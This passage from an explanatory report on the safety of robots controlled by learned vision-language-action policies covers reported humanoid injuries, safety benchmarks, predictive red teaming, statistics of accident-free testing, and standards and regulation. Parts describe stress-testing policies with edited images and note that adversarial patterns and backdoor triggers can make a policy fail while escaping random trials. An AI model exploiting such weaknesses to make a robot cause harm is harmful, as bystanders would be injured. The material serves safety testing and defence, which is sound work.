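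Such a system inherits the slow model's mistakes. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, Agarwal's vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The average collision rate did not reveal the error. It is therefore sensible to let context tighten the basic limits but never loosen them. The arm keeps further away and turns the blade aside if the slow model recognises the knife. The speed and force limits still apply if the model mistakes the knife for a spoon, though they may not prevent a cut.

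Tasks that require touch are harder to fit into this arrangement because the robot must relax its distance limit to do them. Low speed and force limits can make contact safer when the gripper is empty or holding a sleeve. When the gripper holds a blade or a hot pan, the robot has to judge the context correctly, and a simple layer cannot check that judgment.

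## How could anyone show that such a robot is safe enough?

The most direct proof would be a long record of robots working among people without hurting them. Robots with generative policies have not done this long enough to have such a record. Until then, manufacturers have to argue from tests and calculations, because they can learn little about these policies from the few accidents on record.

### What has gone wrong so far?

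Several reported injuries in 2026 involved humanoids performing for the public in China. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes a Unitree humanoid that kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a museum in Hubei. She lost four teeth, and the museum's operator reached a settlement with her family. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to summarise cases, describes the robot's behaviour as "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which leaves open whether a learned policy, a fixed routine or an operator produced the kick.

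On March 21, a dancing humanoid hit a boy in the face in Shaanxi. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes the injury to an AI malfunction and the robot's failure to detect the child. But Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) reports that the robot continued its programmed routine after hitting him. If so, it may have had no way to respond to a child, and the main mistake was to let people stand within reach. A fixed dance can still run on a learned balance controller, so a programmed routine doesn't rule out learned control.

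Another humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen at a show in Xinjiang that had no clear barriers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, nobody has established the exact cause. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports that the parents said staff were operating the robot. That would suggest teleoperation, but it is a single claim from a weak source.

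Two cases from 2025 involve Unitree's H1. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes one to "a programming or sensor error". The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes the other, in which an H1 thrashed about during a test and knocked over the computer controlling it. The engineers regained control only by cutting the power. A stop command that depended on the fallen computer might not have worked. The summary attributes the malfunction to badly tuned balance software but doesn't specify whether that software was learned.

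Industrial robots have caused worse injuries in accidents that show no sign of involving learned control. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker in 2018 who entered a robot's work area to see whether his repair had worked and was killed by the arm. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a worker in 2019 who went inside a machine to fix a laser and closed the interlocked door behind him. Fences don't protect workers who go inside them to make repairs.

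None of these reports traces an injury to hallucination, data bias or an adversarial perturbation in a generative policy. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reports don't show how many hours such robots worked near people. An investigator also couldn't identify a hallucination from a bystander's video. They would need the robot's own camera images, the model version, the action chunk the model produced and the commands that reached the motors.

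### What can a test show?

Cui and colleagues designed LIBERO-Safety to count unsafe contact as well as completed tasks. It has five suites of simulated tasks, each with three levels:

- Grasping: the robot has to pick up objects by a safe part. The objects are first in their usual pose, then shifted, then turned in unfamiliar ways.
- Working with a person: the team first uses a standard scene, then moves the person and the objects, then rewords the instruction.
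- Avoiding obstacles on the table: these are first still, then moving, then of unfamiliar shapes.
- Avoiding a hand that holds an object in mid-air: the hand is first still, then moving, then in an unfamiliar pose.
- Recognising dangerous instructions: the danger is first explicit, then a matter of physical common sense, then hidden in the context.

The team trained eight VLAs on its 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which cover the first two levels of the four physical suites. Touching a forbidden object or pressing too hard ends an episode and counts as a failure. The table gives success rates at the first, second and third levels, rounded to the nearest percent. UniVLA and VLA-JEPA are VLAs that also learn to predict how a scene will change.

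| Model | Grasping | With a person | Table obstacles | Hand in mid-air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79 / 59 / 35 | 85 / 89 / 83 | 58 / 63 / 57 | 55 / 59 / 51 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 65 / 51 / 19 | 75 / 85 / 73 | 55 / 49 / 53 | 51 / 55 / 50 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57 / 44 / 13 | 69 / 81 / 68 | 53 / 46 / 48 | 51 / 52 / 49 |
| VLA-JEPA | 61 / 44 / 17 | 81 / 83 / 59 | 53 / 48 / 49 | 45 / 53 / 47 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50 / 79 / 1 | 68 / 80 / 69 | 65 / 41 / 40 | 61 / 51 / 43 |
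| UniVLA | 37 / 21 / 11 | 47 / 44 / 22 | 39 / 33 / 35 | 18 / 30 / 19 |
| $\pi_0$ | 35 / 38 / 11 | 26 / 30 / 21 | 1 / 11 / 1 | 3 / 5 / 1 |
| OpenVLA | 6 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 22 / 1 | 13 / 3 / 13 | 0 / 21 / 0 |

For $\pi_{0.5}$, moving hands were no harder to avoid than still ones, which is surprising given the earlier experiments on delay. This may be because the simulation, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, does not fully capture hardware latency or unpredictable human behaviour.

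Most failures did not involve a collision. With hands in unfamiliar poses, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. In many of the other failures across the benchmark, the arm hesitated, took a roundabout path until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with exact information about the scene succeeded in 87% of episodes and never collided, so the tasks were mostly feasible.

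Whether the demonstrations included obstacles affected collisions much more than the number of demonstrations did. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, $\pi_{0.5}$ collided in 60.3% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 64.0%. With safe demonstrations around obstacles, raising the number per task from 50 to 500 cut the collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$, which could be chance, and from 20.0% to 11.7% for OpenVLA-OFT.

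The tension between generalisation and safety appeared when the team rearranged the objects on the table. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ barely changed, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. A tester who measured only success would have missed this increase, though its size is uncertain because both collision rates are based on few collisions.

The test on dangerous instructions also included two planners, bringing the number of models to ten. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80% of explicitly harmful instructions, 40% of those at the middle level, and 20% of those with a danger hidden in the context. RynnBrain-CoP, which reasons about physical consequences, refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. These models judged a still image and a sentence, and did not control a robot.

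A low accident rate can also mean that a policy is too clumsy to do damage. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each dangerous task, such as putting a power bank on a cooktop, with harmless versions that need much the same movement, such as putting it on a tray. It also records when the robot comes close to completing the dangerous action, so that a robot that drops the power bank just above the cooktop isn't counted as cautious.

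As four VLAs trained only on harmless tasks got better at them, they also carried out more of the tasks' dangerous counterparts. The same problem appeared on a real robot arm. A test that counted only accidents would have made the least skilled version of each policy look safest. A fair test has to establish first that the robot can make the movement, and then whether it refrains when it should.

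### Can developers predict failures without running the robot?

Testing every change of lighting, furniture and bystander on real hardware is slow. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to find a policy's weak points from edited photographs. Their method has four steps:

1. An image generator edits camera images from the start of ordinary runs, for example by adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model discards edits that don't match the request.
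2. The policy encodes each edited image, and the program measures how far the result lies from the most similar training images.
3. An image counts as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold. The team sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's known failure rate, here about 35%.
4. The predicted success rate under a change $f$ is $1-\alpha_f$, where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited images that count as unfamiliar.

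The team compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real arm, using two diffusion policies and 12 changes. The predicted ranking of the changes, from most to least harmful, correlated with the real ranking at 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 and 19 percentage points.

Majumdar and colleagues say that errors of up to 19 points are roughly within the noise expected from about 20 trials per condition. That seems generous, because with 20 trials and 100 edited images, chance alone should produce an average error of about 10 points at most. The first policy's predictions were therefore about as good as the experiment could show, but the second's were not.

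The method is still useful for deciding what to test next. It correctly predicted that one policy would cope with a person near the table but not with a change in the table's height. The height change cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%. The team then recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the method predicted the worst performance. After being retrained on them, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

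The experiment did not measure how close the arm came to the person. The method also uses only the first image, so it can't detect a hand that arrives later or a change that isn't visible, such as a heavier object.

### How long would a robot have to run without an accident?

If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

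$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 trials this is about 14%. A robot that fails in one of every seven trials would pass such a test about 5% of the time.

For rare events, hours are a better unit than trials. Suppose harmful events occur independently at a constant rate. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$ per hour, the robot has to run without any for

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

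Showing fewer than one harmful event per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years of continuous operation. Each event during the test makes it longer:

| Harmful events during the test | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

A target of one harmful event per 10,000 hours is not demanding, because 10,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would still cause 2,000 harmful events a year. A manufacturer would have to set a separate target for each level of severity, since the acceptable rate depends on whether a typical event is a bruise or a lost eye.

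A fleet of a hundred robots could collect the 30,000 hours in less than two weeks of continuous work, at 300 hours each. But the robots all run the same model, and if none of them works in a home with a toddler, that model hasn't been tested around toddlers.

The hours also have to match the planned use. In a warehouse where someone is within the robot's reach 5% of the time, 30,000 hours include only 1,500 with a person nearby. If the manufacturer then sells the robot for homes where someone is always within reach, the same record supports a limit of only one event per 500 hours. Counting encounters can be more informative than counting hours, although showing a rate below one collision in 10,000 encounters would take 30,000 encounters without a collision.

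Retraining is a further difficulty because a new version of a policy can behave differently in situations the old one handled well. Its developer therefore can't assume that hours of testing on the old version still count. Companies that update their models every few months may never complete such a test on one version unless they spread the hours across a fleet of robots.

### Why do random trials say little about an attacker?

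Random trials estimate how often a robot fails on average across the situations it meets. An attacker needs only one situation in which it fails and can then create that situation deliberately. If $F(x)$ is the probability of failure in situation $x$, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_x[F(x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x F(x).$$

Thirty thousand trials without a failure show that the average is probably below 0.01%. The maximum could still be 100%.

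More random trials don't solve the problem. Even a grid of ten by ten black and white squares has about $10^{30}$ possible patterns, so if only a few mislead the policy, random trials will almost certainly miss them. An attacker can find them by using the model's response to each pattern to choose the next one. Random trials are just as unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

Testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would, with a stated level of access and number of queries, and design new attacks against the robot's defences. Even then, a search that finds no weakness does not prove that there is none. A mathematical guarantee could show more than a search can, though CertVLA's guarantee has the limits described earlier.

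### What do the rules require?

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. Its second part now includes the material from ISO/TS 15066, including contact limits and protective distance. The standard's requirements for safety functions, such as a protective stop, apply whatever software plans the robot's movements. The standard also covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety, but it does not specify what a learned policy's training data should contain.

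A protective stop is harder to define for a robot that balances. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that is designed to work close to people. According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Kneeling reduces the danger of a fall, but it is a movement and takes time. If it took one second, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would come 1.6 m closer before it was down.

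The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The wording does not make clear whether this includes a network that no longer changes after training. A machine with such behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. These limits are easier to specify for a robot that packs boxes than for one that helps around the house. The regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions and protection against accidental and deliberate corruption of safety-related software and data.

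The EU's AI Act addresses the three hazards more directly. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. Developers must train such a system on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine that data for biases. The system must be accurate and robust, and resist poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. These duties were due to apply to AI in products from August 2, 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as August 2028, so the date may have changed.

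A policy that plans movements is not necessarily a safety component. If a separate scanner and brake protect people, a manufacturer can argue that the policy has no safety function, and the strictest duties may then not apply to it. This rewards a sound design, but it can also leave the policy's training data outside the assessment even when a biased policy could hurt someone within the scanner's limits.

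The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for learned robot control. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and must follow rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs. The voluntary industry standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that nobody has yet tested how product liability and consumer protection laws apply to injuries from AI-powered robots. It is unclear whether the user, the robot's manufacturer or the model's developer would be responsible.

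Researchers have studied these rules less than the robots themselves. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) argues that governance must also settle whether a humanoid should act at all in a given situation, and on whose authority.

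### Do existing safety methods fit learned robots?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that makes protective functions reliable enough for the risk they control. For many protective functions on industrial robots, the usual target is "performance level d", which means between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. By the formula above, one robot would need about 340 years of testing to show even the weaker end of that range. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of components and the benefit of duplicate parts and self-checks. They also follow a strict development process to limit design errors.

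The argument for adapting these methods is that they suit the simple safety layers discussed earlier, since a calculation about a scanner and a brake remains valid when the developer retrains the policy. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) expresses the same view in its title.

The argument against these methods is that they were designed for a different kind of fault. A second relay helps because relays wear out largely independently, but a second copy of a network with the same settings makes the same mistake on the same image. Engineers can also check conventional software against a specification, but nobody has written a complete one for telling a hand from a glove in every kitchen. Barez adds that industrial standards rely on mapping a robot's path and containing the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire, which doesn't work when the robot plans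 on the spot.

Yet Barez proposes remedies close to conventional ones: zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and an emergency brake that works when the AI fails. These do not solve the problem of context, which the knife example illustrated earlier. Barez gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water, where the same tilt of the kettle can fill a mug or scald a child's hand.

A manufacturer whose robot moves light boxes with a padded gripper could base most of its safety argument on force, speed and separation, which existing methods handle well. If the robot pours boiling water near people, the manufacturer would also need evidence about the policy itself, from paired tests like those in HazardArena and from tens of thousands of hours of comparable use.
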